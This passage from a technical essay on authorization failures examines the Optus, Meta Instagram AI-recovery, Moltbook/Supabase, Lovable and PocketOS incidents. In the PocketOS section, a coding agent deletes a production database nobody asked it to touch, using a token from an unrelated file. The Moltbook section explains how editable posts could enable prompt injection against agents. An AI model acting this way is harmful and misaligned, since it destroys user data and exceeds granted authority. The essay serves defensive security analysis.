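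The class action and both regulators' cases are due for hearing in 2027. Justice Jonathan Beach set aside eight weeks from 7 June 2027 for the first trial, which could start as early as April (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). In April 2026, he still expected the Optus trial to come shortly before a similar one against the health insurer Medibank in October 2027 (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*).

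The theoretical maximum penalties are very large because the law sets them per contravention. ACMA alleges 3.6 million contraventions, one for each active customer, with a maximum of A$250,000 each, or A$900 billion in total. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, alleges 9.5 million at up to A$2.22 million each, or about A$21 trillion. The court will decide the actual amount if it finds against Optus, and these totals are almost no guide to what it will be. Optus also disputes ACMA's count, according to iTnews' *Optus reins in speculation of data breach penalty size*. The OAIC also wants the court to order audits, according to Sinha (2025), *Optus faces multimillion-dollar penalties, audits in Australian privacy case*.

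### Instagram's account recovery tool

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to its *Customer support* product page, the assistant can explain how to do something or, if the user prefers, do it directly. The listed actions include resetting a password and changing contact information.

This support included High Touch Support, a tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email a password reset link to an address they gave. Anyone who opens such a link can choose a new password, so the link is a bearer token for the account, and the process is safe only if the link goes to the account's owner. The system was supposed to compare the address with the one on the account and refuse to send the link if they didn't match.

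It did not do this reliably. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, says that when someone supplied an address with no previous connection to the account, the system sent the link there. The recipient could then set a new password and, on many accounts, log in. As in the invoice example, the attacker named somebody else's record and the system did not check whose it was.

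404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* made the attacks public. The targets included the dormant Obama-era White House account and the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, a senior member of the US Space Force. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* adds that attackers sought short, early-registered usernames, which people sell.

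Meta writes that on 31 May, the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding link the faulty path had produced. All About Cookies cites a TechCrunch report that attacks continued into 2 June. These claims conflict unless attackers were using accounts they already controlled or had found another way in.

### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Meta also notified Maine. The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later.

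Meta calls its count an upper bound. It counted users who met all of these conditions:

- Someone reset their password through the support tool.
- They had not turned on two-factor authentication.
- An unauthorised person had probably accessed the account.

Some of the people who reset these passwords may have been the real owners. For example, an owner who no longer used the email address on their account might have asked for the link at a new one and received it because of the bug. That would look much like an attack in Meta's records, so 20,225 is an upper bound on the number of accounts the attackers compromised. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* mistakenly says at one point that they compromised "at least" that many, but later explains the upper bound correctly.

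The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound on probable takeovers, but the number of bypasses could be higher. The figure leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication, even if the system sent a stranger a reset link for them. Sending each of those links was a bypass, whether or not the stranger then got in.

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone. It protected accounts in this case because it did not depend on the recovery system. An attacker who had changed the password still needed a code to log in, so they could not read the owner's messages. This protection would have failed if the recovery tool could also have switched off the second factor for anyone who asked, so designers of such tools should be especially careful with that function.

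Meta says it does not know what information the attackers viewed, if any. They could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, warns that the attackers may also have accessed Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account.

### Did the assistant fail?

Meta said in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". By Meta's account, the AI assistant had little to do with the breach. It correctly forwarded a request for a reset link, and conventional software failed to verify the address.

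Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* agrees that the assistant behaved as designed and that a check elsewhere never ran. But it calls the assistant a confused deputy because it used its own power over accounts on behalf of people who had no right to them. The term comes from a 1988 case involving a compiler.

Stack Overflow also argues that much real-world authorization "was never written as software at all". It depended on the judgment of support workers, who might notice a stranger trying to redirect a celebrity's recovery email and refuse. Engineers built the systems behind those workers on the assumption that a sensible person would be making the requests. If a company replaces the worker with an AI agent, the unwritten check disappears without producing an error message.

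This is a good general warning, and anyone replacing a human step with an agent should find out what the person used to check. But it applies less clearly to Meta. In its letter, Meta says the system did not properly perform verification and promises to "fix the authentication check", which suggests that it had always intended software to do the job. Stack Overflow itself says that another part of the system was supposed to verify the address. If so, Meta had written the rule down and the code failed to apply it. No public evidence shows that human workers made this decision before Meta introduced the tool.

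Human judgment is also a weaker check than the argument implies. Support workers believe convincing stories too, and criminals have talked them into handing over accounts for decades. But a stranger who must persuade a person each time will probably take over fewer accounts, and one of the workers may mention the odd requests to a colleague. The attackers here took over as many as 460 accounts a day on average, and it seems unlikely that they could have done so by telephone without someone noticing.

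Both readings fit the facts. Meta's better explains what broke, but it is less convincing as a defence of the tool. Meta advertised a secure way to recover accounts, and users had no reason to care which component did the verifying. A recovery tool that sends the link to the wrong person has failed, even if its chat replies were all correct.

### What a better model would have changed

Stack Overflow's claim that a more capable model "would have handed over the same accounts with better grammar" is nearly right. A model that was better at recognising suspicious requests might have refused some of them, particularly for famous accounts, because an organisation like the White House is unlikely to contact Instagram support from a newly created email address.

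For most accounts, though, the conversation contains too little information to tell the owner from an attacker. An owner who has lost access to an old mailbox will say so and offer a new address, and an attacker can send the same message. Even a very capable model can't tell identical messages apart, so if it refuses the attacker, it must also refuse the owner. Other clues, such as the request's apparent location, help only until attackers learn to fake them. According to Stack Overflow, attackers got past a location check at Meta by using a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

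Attackers can also try again. Suppose a better model refused 95% of fraudulent requests and each attempt was independent. An attacker who asked 20 times would still have a 64% chance of getting the link at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker can change the wording between them and keep whatever works.

There is no good reason to have a language model compare the address the user gave with the one on the account. Any recent model could have done this for Meta if given the account's address, but a line of ordinary code can do it too, uses almost no compute, and gives the same answer however persuasive the user is.

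### An ownership check for someone who cannot log in

Stack Overflow proposes an ownership check instead. Before changing an account, the function looks up who is making the request and refuses unless that person owns the account. The identity comes from the authenticated session, not from the chat, so nothing the attacker types can affect the result. This check would have stopped the attacks, provided every path to the function included it.

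Requiring an authenticated session would also have made the tool refuse nearly everyone it was built for. People use account recovery because they can't log in, so they don't have an authenticated session.

Recovery therefore needs other evidence of ownership, usually access to a mailbox or phone number that the owner registered earlier. Who asks for the link then matters little, because only someone who can open the registered mailbox can use it. Meta plans to verify addresses this way before sending a reset. It calls this an authentication check, which is a reasonable term because a logged-out user proves who they are by reading the registered mailbox.

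A simpler design would make the mistake harder to repeat. The fault that Meta describes amounts to the first of these two functions:

```
BEFORE: the caller chooses where the link goes

sendResetLink(account, address):
    email a reset link to address

AFTER: the function looks up the address itself

sendResetLink(account):
    email a reset link to account.registeredAddress
```

The second version has no address to verify, because the caller can't supply one. Even an assistant that a stranger had completely fooled could send the link only to the owner. This is better than adding a comparison to each path that leads to the function, because developers will eventually add another path.

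The session-based check is still necessary for changing the registered address. Reports differ on whether the attackers changed that address. According to Meta, the system emailed the reset link straight to an address not connected to the account. 404 Media and SecurityWeek describe attackers asking the chatbot to add their own address to the account and then resetting the password. If that is how it worked, comparing addresses before sending the link would not have been enough, because the attacker's address would already have been the registered one. A logged-out user should be able to request a link only to the address already on the account, and only the authenticated owner should be able to replace that address.

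This leaves users who have lost their password, mailbox and phone number. The system has nothing on file to check them against, so someone has to weigh other evidence, such as identity documents. A company could require a human decision, or write to the old address and wait several days for an objection before changing anything. Either would annoy some genuine owners, but these requests are probably a small share of the total, and it makes little sense to weaken the check for all accounts to handle them quickly.

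### An abandoned path and a new one

Optus's weak path was one it had stopped using, while Meta's weakness was a bug behind a new service that gave the public another way to trigger a password reset. Reviewing only abandoned endpoints or only new features would have missed one of the two problems. A more useful starting point is the effector, the function that returned Optus's customer data or mailed Meta's reset link. Engineers can list everything that can call it, then look for the authorization check on each route.

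Both failures also occurred where one component relied on another. The Optus API depended on an access control that had worked in 2017, and Meta's assistant depended on the recovery system for verification. A team could test its own component and correctly conclude that it worked as designed. Meta's statement that the tool functioned as intended is an example. Somebody has to be responsible for testing the whole route, from the request to the email or the customer record.

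Optus took four years to find the faulty control on the subdomain but noticed the attack within three days, perhaps because the attacker took so much data so quickly. Meta took 44 days to notice the attack and has not said when the bug first appeared. A few hundred resets a day would be easy to miss among the ordinary recovery requests on a service as large as Instagram.

Stack Overflow suggests that monitoring could have revealed the same privileged action repeated across accounts with nothing in common. A more specific signal would have been the number of reset links sent to addresses not on the account, which should have been zero. This is easy to recommend in hindsight, because a team that had thought to count these mismatches would probably have blocked them. But a separate team could count them from the mail server's records without knowing how the recovery code worked, and so catch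 a mistake its developers had not imagined.

Victims can also alert a company to an attack, if it gives them a way to do so. Users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they could not reach a human at Meta about the problem. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong, who lost her own account, said Meta did not contact users directly until the press had reported the attacks. The owner of a stolen account is often the first person to know that the recovery system has failed, so a company that handles these complaints entirely by chatbot may be discarding its earliest evidence.

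Meta has said it will also review similar recovery systems across its other platforms. According to ACMA, Optus could have done the same in August 2021, thirteen months before the attack, but it fixed only the website where it had found the error.

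## Moltbook, 2026: a database open because no rule closed it

At the end of January 2026, anyone on the internet could read and change everything in the database behind Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the cloud security company that found the problem, traces it to a single configuration setting. The database could have checked every request, but nobody had switched the checking on, and it allowed requests by default. In the Next.js, Optus and Meta cases, someone had written a check, but it didn't run or didn't work.

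### A browser that talks to the database

In Dana's invoicing application, her browser sends requests to code on a server, which then queries the database. Many newer applications leave out that server. The developer rents a hosted database, and code in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to it.

Moltbook's database ran on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Its Data API lets browsers read and change tables over the web. Each request carries a key that identifies the project. The key is in the page's code, so every visitor downloads it. A logged-in visitor's browser also sends a token that identifies the visitor.

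Publishing the key is safe only if the database checks, row by row, who may read or write. Nothing else in this design can enforce those permissions, because the developer's code runs in Dana's browser, where she can change what it requests.

The database therefore both decides whether to allow a request and carries it out. Its rules have the advantage of applying to every request for a table, whichever page sent it, but there is no second check to catch a mistake in a rule. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who thinks applications should fetch data for users instead of letting them access the database directly. He says of direct access, "The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

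### Two invoices and three settings

PostgreSQL can control access to individual rows with a feature called row-level security, which a table's owner can switch on or off. When it is on, PostgreSQL checks each row against rules called policies before applying the conditions in the user's query.

Suppose the invoices table has two rows. Invoice 1024 belongs to Dana, and invoice 1025 belongs to Omar, a clerk at the rival firm. Dana, Omar and visitors who haven't logged in all have permission to use the table as a whole. The ownership policy is one line:

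```
allow if row.owner = current user
```

PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the relevant chapter of its documentation, gives these results:

| Row-level security | Dana sees | Omar sees | A logged-out visitor sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 1024 and 1025 | 1024 and 1025 | 1024 and 1025 |
| On, with no policy | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| On, with the ownership policy | 1024 | 1025 | nothing |

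The first setting is default-allow and the second is default-deny. In the third, the policy covers changing rows as well as reading them, so Dana cannot delete Omar's invoice or create one in his name. The logged-out visitor sees nothing because PostgreSQL returns a row only when the policy evaluates to true, and a comparison with a missing user does not evaluate to true.

A table can have several policies, and by default PostgreSQL combines them with "or":

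visible(row) = policy₁(row) or policy₂(row) or …

With no policies, the result is never true, so the second setting hides every row. If a developer adds a policy that is always true, every row becomes visible, even though the ownership policy is still in place. PostgreSQL also has "restrictive" policies, which it combines with "and", but a developer has to specify them explicitly.

Row-level security doesn't normally apply to the table's owner, and it never applies to superusers. A developer who tests from the owner's account will see both invoices in all three settings and could easily conclude that the table works.

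### How a new table came to be open

PostgreSQL creates tables with row-level security off. This default is reasonable if only the company's own server can connect to the database, because the server's code can check permissions.

Supabase's second default gave logged-in and logged-out visitors permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the database's standard "public" section, according to the announcement that ended it (Supabase, 2026). This was also convenient, because a new table worked in the browser immediately. Supabase says that a person used to review each change to the database and switch on row-level security.

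Each default left access control to someone else, so together they opened each new table to the whole internet until someone remembered to close it.

### What was open at Moltbook

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site. He had described what he wanted to an AI tool, which wrote the software, a practice known as vibe coding. Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found the public key within minutes. When they used it to request data, the database returned it as if they were administrators.

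About 4.75 million records were open, including:

- 1.5 million tokens, one for each registered agent
- 4,060 private conversations between agents
- the email addresses of people who owned agents or had signed up for a future product

The agents' tokens were bearer tokens, so anyone who copied one could post and send messages as that agent. Some private conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so a fault at Moltbook could cost people money elsewhere. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens.

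Visitors could also write to the database, which Wiz confirmed by editing an existing post. Because AI agents read Moltbook's posts, an attacker could have edited one for prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an agent will read them and follow them as if they came from its user. Wiz did not test how many agents would have followed such instructions.

Replacing the key would not have fixed the problem, because every visitor would have downloaded the new one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* blames the key, calling its exposure a "single point of failure", but also quotes Wiz's explanation that the key is safe to publish when row-level security is on.

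### Four fixes in an hour and a half

The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported it. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January and then kept testing as he worked. Its timeline uses Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports that the agents table is open |
| 23:29 | First fix: agents, owners and site administrators |
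| 1 February, 00:13 | Second fix: private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Third fix: the maintainer blocks writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables: product sign-ups, identity verifications and developers' applications |
| 01:00 | Fourth fix: all tables |

The first fix closed the table that Wiz had reported and two others. The private messages stayed open for 44 minutes after that fix, and the sign-up table, which held 29,631 email addresses, stayed open for 91 minutes after it.

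Reading a post and changing it require separate permissions, and visitors still had both. The maintainer probably missed this because posts are public, so somebody looking for exposed secrets has no reason to worry about the posts table. Wiz later found the sign-up table through the database's second web interface, GraphQL, which could describe its own structure.

Closing tables one at a time works only if somebody has a complete list of them. It would have been safer to remove visitors' access to every table at once and then restore what the site needed. This would have broken Moltbook for a while at the height of its publicity, but it would have closed the tables nobody had thought of. The maintainer finished within three hours of the first report, which was fast compared with the Optus and Next.js cases.

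The agents table also needed more than an ownership policy. Each row held an agent's secret token alongside its name and follower count, which public profiles normally show. A policy that let everyone read the row would have exposed the token too, because row-level security does not hide individual columns. PostgreSQL's example of a password table avoids this by granting the public access only to named columns. Moving the tokens to a separate table would also have worked.

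### The scan of Lovable's showcase

A year before Moltbook, two employees of the coding company Replit scanned for the same fault in many applications made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions. Lovable applications typically used Supabase, and their browser code sent requests directly to the database.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) explains how he and his colleague Kody Low ran the scan. They obtained a list of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase, which had an open table of its own. Their script visited each project's homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and checked whether those services would return more data than the page had requested. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of the projects (10.3%).

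The true share of faulty projects in the showcase could be higher, because the script checked only homepages and never logged in. It could also be a little lower, because some of the tables the script flagged may be public on purpose. Projects that people chose to show off may not represent everything made with Lovable.

Replit competes with Lovable, so Palmer had an interest in the result. But at least some of the exposure was real. Albergotti reports that on 14 April 2025 an engineer who had no part in the scan said publicly that it had taken him 47 minutes to extract home addresses, personal debts and secret keys from several sites on Lovable's recommendation page.

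Palmer and Low had written to Lovable on 21 March. Lovable acknowledged the email on 24 March but, by Palmer's account, never gave a substantive reply. On 24 April it released a security scanner that checked whether a table had any policy but not what the policy allowed. The vulnerability became public on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable replied on X that "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and promised to keep improving.

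Lovable also disputes that the vulnerability is its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records Lovable's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. That argument is much weaker from Lovable than it would be from a company that sells databases to engineers. Customers who have never heard of row-level security can't meaningfully take responsibility for it, and Lovable had told users in April that it would help keep their applications secure "even if you don't know anything about security".

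The scanner's limits soon became clear. On 24 May Palmer returned to Linkable, the site maintained by a Lovable employee where he had first noticed the problem. The database now restricted logged-in users, but a request with no login could still read everything. He could also add a record that marked his own account as paid. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a similar mistake in an education application, which blocked logged-in users but gave anonymous visitors full access, exposing 18,697 user records. A test that only checked whether a rule existed would probably have passed both sites.

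More recent figures cover more tools but give less detail about the cause. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Most websites are supposed to be public, so the 380,000 figure is not a count of faults. Neither survey shows how often the AI tool was to blame and how often its user was. Studies that test AI-written code for missing checks are better suited to that question.

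### When the check itself breaks

Default-allow means that software permits a request because no rule covers it. It is easy to confuse with failing open, where a rule exists but the check can't finish, perhaps because of an error or a timeout, and the software lets the request through anyway.

```
DEFAULT-ALLOW
    no rule covers this request: allow

FAILING OPEN
    a rule says to ask the policy server
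    the server does not answer: allow
```

A system can have either fault without the other. For example, the invoices table is default-deny when it has a correct ownership policy, but an application could still fail open if it showed a stored copy of every invoice whenever the database was slow to respond.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) and the FBI described a case in which attackers caused the failure themselves. Russian state-sponsored hackers had taken over an account and gained administrator rights on the network of an organisation that used Duo, a two-factor authentication service. They edited a file that maps server names to network addresses, so that requests meant for Duo's server went back to the computer that had sent them. Duo for Windows could no longer reach the server, and because it failed open by default, it stopped requiring the second factor.

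Duo checks identity, so this was a failure of authentication, but an authorization check can fail in the same way. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to break the check, which is often easier than fooling it. CISA advised organisations to configure their login checks so that they could not fail open.

Failing closed, which means refusing requests when a check breaks, can cause outages. On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services returned errors because of a fault in Service Control, a component that checks requests against policies. In its report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google blames a new quota check that lacked proper error handling. In a copy of the report published by Ventrata, Google promises to divide Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it still serves requests when a check fails.

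Failing open seems right for quota checks. If one fails open for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance. An authorization check that fails open for an hour could let strangers copy the customer database, and restarting the check won't get the data back. Engineers should therefore decide separately for each check whether it fails open or closed, which is easier if one program does not perform them all.

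### What Supabase and Amazon changed

Supabase had tightened some defaults before Moltbook. In a January review of the previous year's security work, Supabase (2026) says it had begun switching on row-level security for tables created in its Dashboard, the website where customers manage their databases. It also emailed owners about unprotected tables. But the Dashboard default did not cover tables created by scripts or AI coding tools, which probably create most of a vibe-coded site's tables.

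In April 2026 Supabase announced that it would end its automatic permissions and close new tables to the Data API until someone explicitly grants access. It began gradually rolling this out as the default for new projects on 30 May and scheduled it for existing projects on 30 October. Supabase's *Changelog* lists two related changes from the same year. New projects no longer have GraphQL switched on automatically, and the public key no longer gives access to the Data API's description of a project's tables.

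The new default doesn't cover tables that already existed or functions stored in the database. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so a table that somebody forgot in 2024 is still open. Supabase's *Securing your API* warns that every role can call a new function unless the developer revokes a separate default, and row-level security doesn't apply to functions. Some of the endpoints in Palmer's scan were functions that returned secret keys.

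Amazon made a comparable change to S3, its service for storing files in containers called buckets. Buckets had always been private by default, so when one was public, somebody had usually made it public. In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides such decisions. AWS's *Heads-Up*, from Amazon's cloud division, explains that the setting was already on for buckets created through its website and would now also be on for buckets created by programs. Amazon rolled out the change between 5 and 28 April 2023 (AWS, 2023). According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), the change, like Supabase's, did not affect what customers already had.

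### Do strict defaults produce "allow all" rules?

Some developers object that strict defaults mostly move the problem into the rules developers write. When a strict default breaks the application, the quickest repair for a developer in a hurry is a rule that allows everything. The table is then as open as before, but it looks as if someone has considered who should have access.

This is plausible, particularly for row-level security. When a table has no policy, PostgreSQL returns an empty result without an error, so the developer sees a blank page and may try changes until the data appears. Palmer's technical description of the Lovable flaw, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), specifically warns against policies that are always true.

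To make its new default less frustrating, Supabase now responds to a request for a closed table with an error that names the missing permission and the command that grants it, partly so that an AI coding agent can correct itself. But the sample error in Supabase's announcement does not mention row-level security. If that is switched off, an agent that only runs the suggested command lets logged-out visitors read the whole table. Supabase tells developers in the announcement to treat the permission, row-level security and the policies as one unit, and an agent that follows this advice will avoid the problem. For anyone whose application breaks, Supabase also offers a way to restore visitors' permissions on every table in the standard section at once.

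I think the objection is right about tables that an application's pages use and wrong about the rest.

A developer writes an "allow all" rule because something visible has stopped working. Moltbook's sign-up form had to add email addresses to a table, but no visitor needed to read the list. A default that denied access would have kept the list private without causing complaints.

Amazon's setting deals with the "allow all" rule more directly. If someone tries to make a new bucket public, S3 rejects the rule. They must first remove the block, which requires a separate permission that a company can withhold from most of its staff. This works well for storage because, as AWS says, most applications don't need public buckets. A similar block would suit Moltbook's tokens and private messages, but not its posts, which everyone is supposed to read.

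For tables like that, somebody still has to test the rule. The simplest test is to log out, request the data, and then try to change it. In April 2026, Supabase added a tool for the read part of this test. It runs a request as any kind of user and shows which policies applied.

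## PocketOS, 2026: a token made for domain names that could delete a database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was working on something else and used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names. Railway, the company that hosted the database, accepted the request because the token also permitted deletions.

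Moltbook's database had no access rule to apply, but Railway's authorization check applied the token's scope correctly. The deletion still counts as a bypass because nobody at PocketOS had meant to give the token permission to delete the database.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The fullest account of the deletion is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives this order of events:

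1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
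5. It sent Railway's API a single request with this token. Railway deleted the production volume and its backups without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is plausible, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of source code. Taken literally, the rule did not cover deleting a volume, although its purpose was clear enough.

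The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he describes 23 April as the day before it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also gives 24 April. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a news article that gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

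### What the founder and Railway say about the token

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool. He says he received no warning that it could also delete production volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. In his view, "every token is effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full powers.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest scope Railway offers. He says a token with the right scope existed, but "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

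Crane's and Railway's accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crane is wrong that every token is unlimited, because Railway also issues tokens limited to a single workspace or environment. But he could not have created a token just for domains, and Railway concedes that its interface led customers towards the broadest type of token.

Railway had reason to expect this mistake. When it introduced a new way for outside applications to get access in January 2026, it wrote that users had previously needed to create a token with the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026).

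Railway's support staff had also recommended broad tokens to customers who were struggling with narrow ones. In pascal's *API key with restricted scope?*, an older thread on its forum, a customer could not get a token for a single project to work, and an employee suggested an account token instead. The customer eventually discovered that project tokens had to go in a different header, which Railway's documentation did not mention at the time. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, another customer, jjao, had not realised that workspace tokens and account tokens were different.

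### Counting the excess

Over-scoping can be measured, at least roughly. Let N be the set of permissions that a task needs and P the set that the token carries. The excess is the set of permissions in P that are not in N:

excess = P − N

Suppose Dana manages her employer's Railway account. The employer's workspace has two projects, the invoicing application and a public website, and each has a production and a staging environment. Dana also has a personal workspace with one project, again with production and staging, which makes six environments in total.

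Suppose also that the API allows eight operations in each environment: add a domain, remove a domain, read settings, change settings, deploy code, read logs, create a volume and delete a volume. The real API has many more. If a permission is one operation in one environment, the account has 48 permissions.

Dana wants a token for adding and removing domains in the invoicing application's production environment, so N contains two permissions. The first three rows of the table use the token types in Railway's *Public API* documentation. Railway does not offer the token types in the last two rows.

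| Token | Permissions (P) | Excess (P − N) | Environments where it can delete a volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 48 | 46 | 6 |
| Workspace | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Project, for invoicing production | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Domains only, whole account | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Domains only, invoicing production | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the project token instead of the account token removes 40 of the 46 excess permissions. But one of the remaining six allows deleting the invoicing database, which is probably the worst thing anyone could do with the account. The domains-only token for the whole account has more excess permissions than the project token, but it cannot delete any data.

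The number of excess permissions is only a rough guide to the danger, because reading a log counts the same as deleting a database. Anyone using this measure should also look for the most harmful excess permission. The count also leaves out how long a token lasts. PocketOS's token was long-lived, but the agent could not have used one that expired after the domain work.

The opposite difference, N − P, is the set of permissions that a task needs but the token lacks. As with default-deny and default-allow, people notice missing permissions much sooner than excess ones. A developer who tries broader tokens until one works will therefore tend to end up with too much access and have no obvious reason to reduce it.

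P also depends on which systems accept the credential, whatever its issuer intended. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself in October 2026. The attacker obtained a credential that Railway's build servers used to turn customers' code into running applications. Railway had intended it only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. The attacker used that system to read records of other builds, including some of the variables that customers had supplied.

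### Would a project token have prevented the deletion?

A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because project tokens work in only one environment. But Crane needed the token for custom domains, which are the addresses customers visit, so it would most likely have had to be a production token, and the volume was in production.

That token could probably have deleted the volume too. A customer, 0xsikipon, reported in September 2026 that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes (*Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*). Railway had not confirmed this in the thread.

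The same may not have been true in April. According to the customer, Railway refuses to let a project token rename a volume because the request names the volume but not its environment, so there is nothing to compare with the token's scope. The deletion request that Crane published also named only a volume, so Railway might have refused it from a project token too. It would be unwise to rely on that, because the refusal would result only from the request's design, which could change.

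Railway's account, workspace and project tokens cover different resources, but customers cannot choose which operations a token permits on those resources. Limiting the token's resources would have protected PocketOS's other environments. Allowing domain changes in production while forbidding deletions there would have required a limit on operations.

Other hosts do limit which operations a token can perform. According to Akamai's cloud documentation page *Delete a volume*, deletion requires a scope for reading and writing volumes, so a token with only a domains scope could not delete one. The volume scope is still fairly broad, because a program that needs it to create volumes can presumably also delete them. Akamai also warns that deletion cannot be undone.

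Railway customers have a partial workaround. When mariocodesforfun asked on the forum about read-only access, they were told that tokens inherit their user's access to the workspace. A company could therefore invite an extra user with a limited role and create the token from that user's account. For outside applications, Railway offers viewer, member and admin levels of access. Both options are safer than full account access, but neither can limit a token to domains.

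### Two ways to delete a volume

Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced in August 2025 that customers would be able to recover deleted volumes for 48 hours. Eight months later, this applied to volumes deleted through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, but not to volumes deleted through the API.

An employee explained the difference in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another forum thread. The dashboard used a path with a grace period, while the operation that the agent called had none. Optus had made a similar mistake when it repaired its access control on only one of two addresses. Here is a simplified version of the fault and a repair:

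```
BEFORE: the result depends on the route

deleteFromDashboard(volume):
    schedule the deletion for 48 hours from now

deleteFromAPI(volume):
    delete the volume and its backups now

AFTER: both routes call the same function

deleteVolume(volume):
    schedule the deletion of the volume and its backups for 48 hours from now
    email the owner a link to cancel it
```

Even with the delay, Railway would authorize the agent's request, and PocketOS's service would probably still go down. But Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost the full 48 hours to reverse it.

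This protection works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the data would be permanently gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returned to work. The email helps if someone reads it before then.

The token used to request the deletion must also be unable to cancel the delay, because an agent trying to finish its task might cancel it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot tells a customer that the 48-hour window "cannot be shortened". Roboflow, which hosts image-recognition projects, applies its delayed deletion to the dashboard, API and command line. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) adds that customers can control who may delete and restore each type of resource.

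Delayed deletion can be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a deleted volume still listed and kept repeating the command, thinking it had failed. An agent could make the same mistake and try something more drastic, so the list should show that a deletion is pending.

A delay also cannot protect secrets, because restoring a volume doesn't undo the leak of a password. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, so the agent could presumably have read passwords stored there.

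### The recovery and the changes at Railway

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, because the backup PocketOS had restored was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane believed the newer backups had been deleted with the volume because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted its backups. But Railway also keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. He says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

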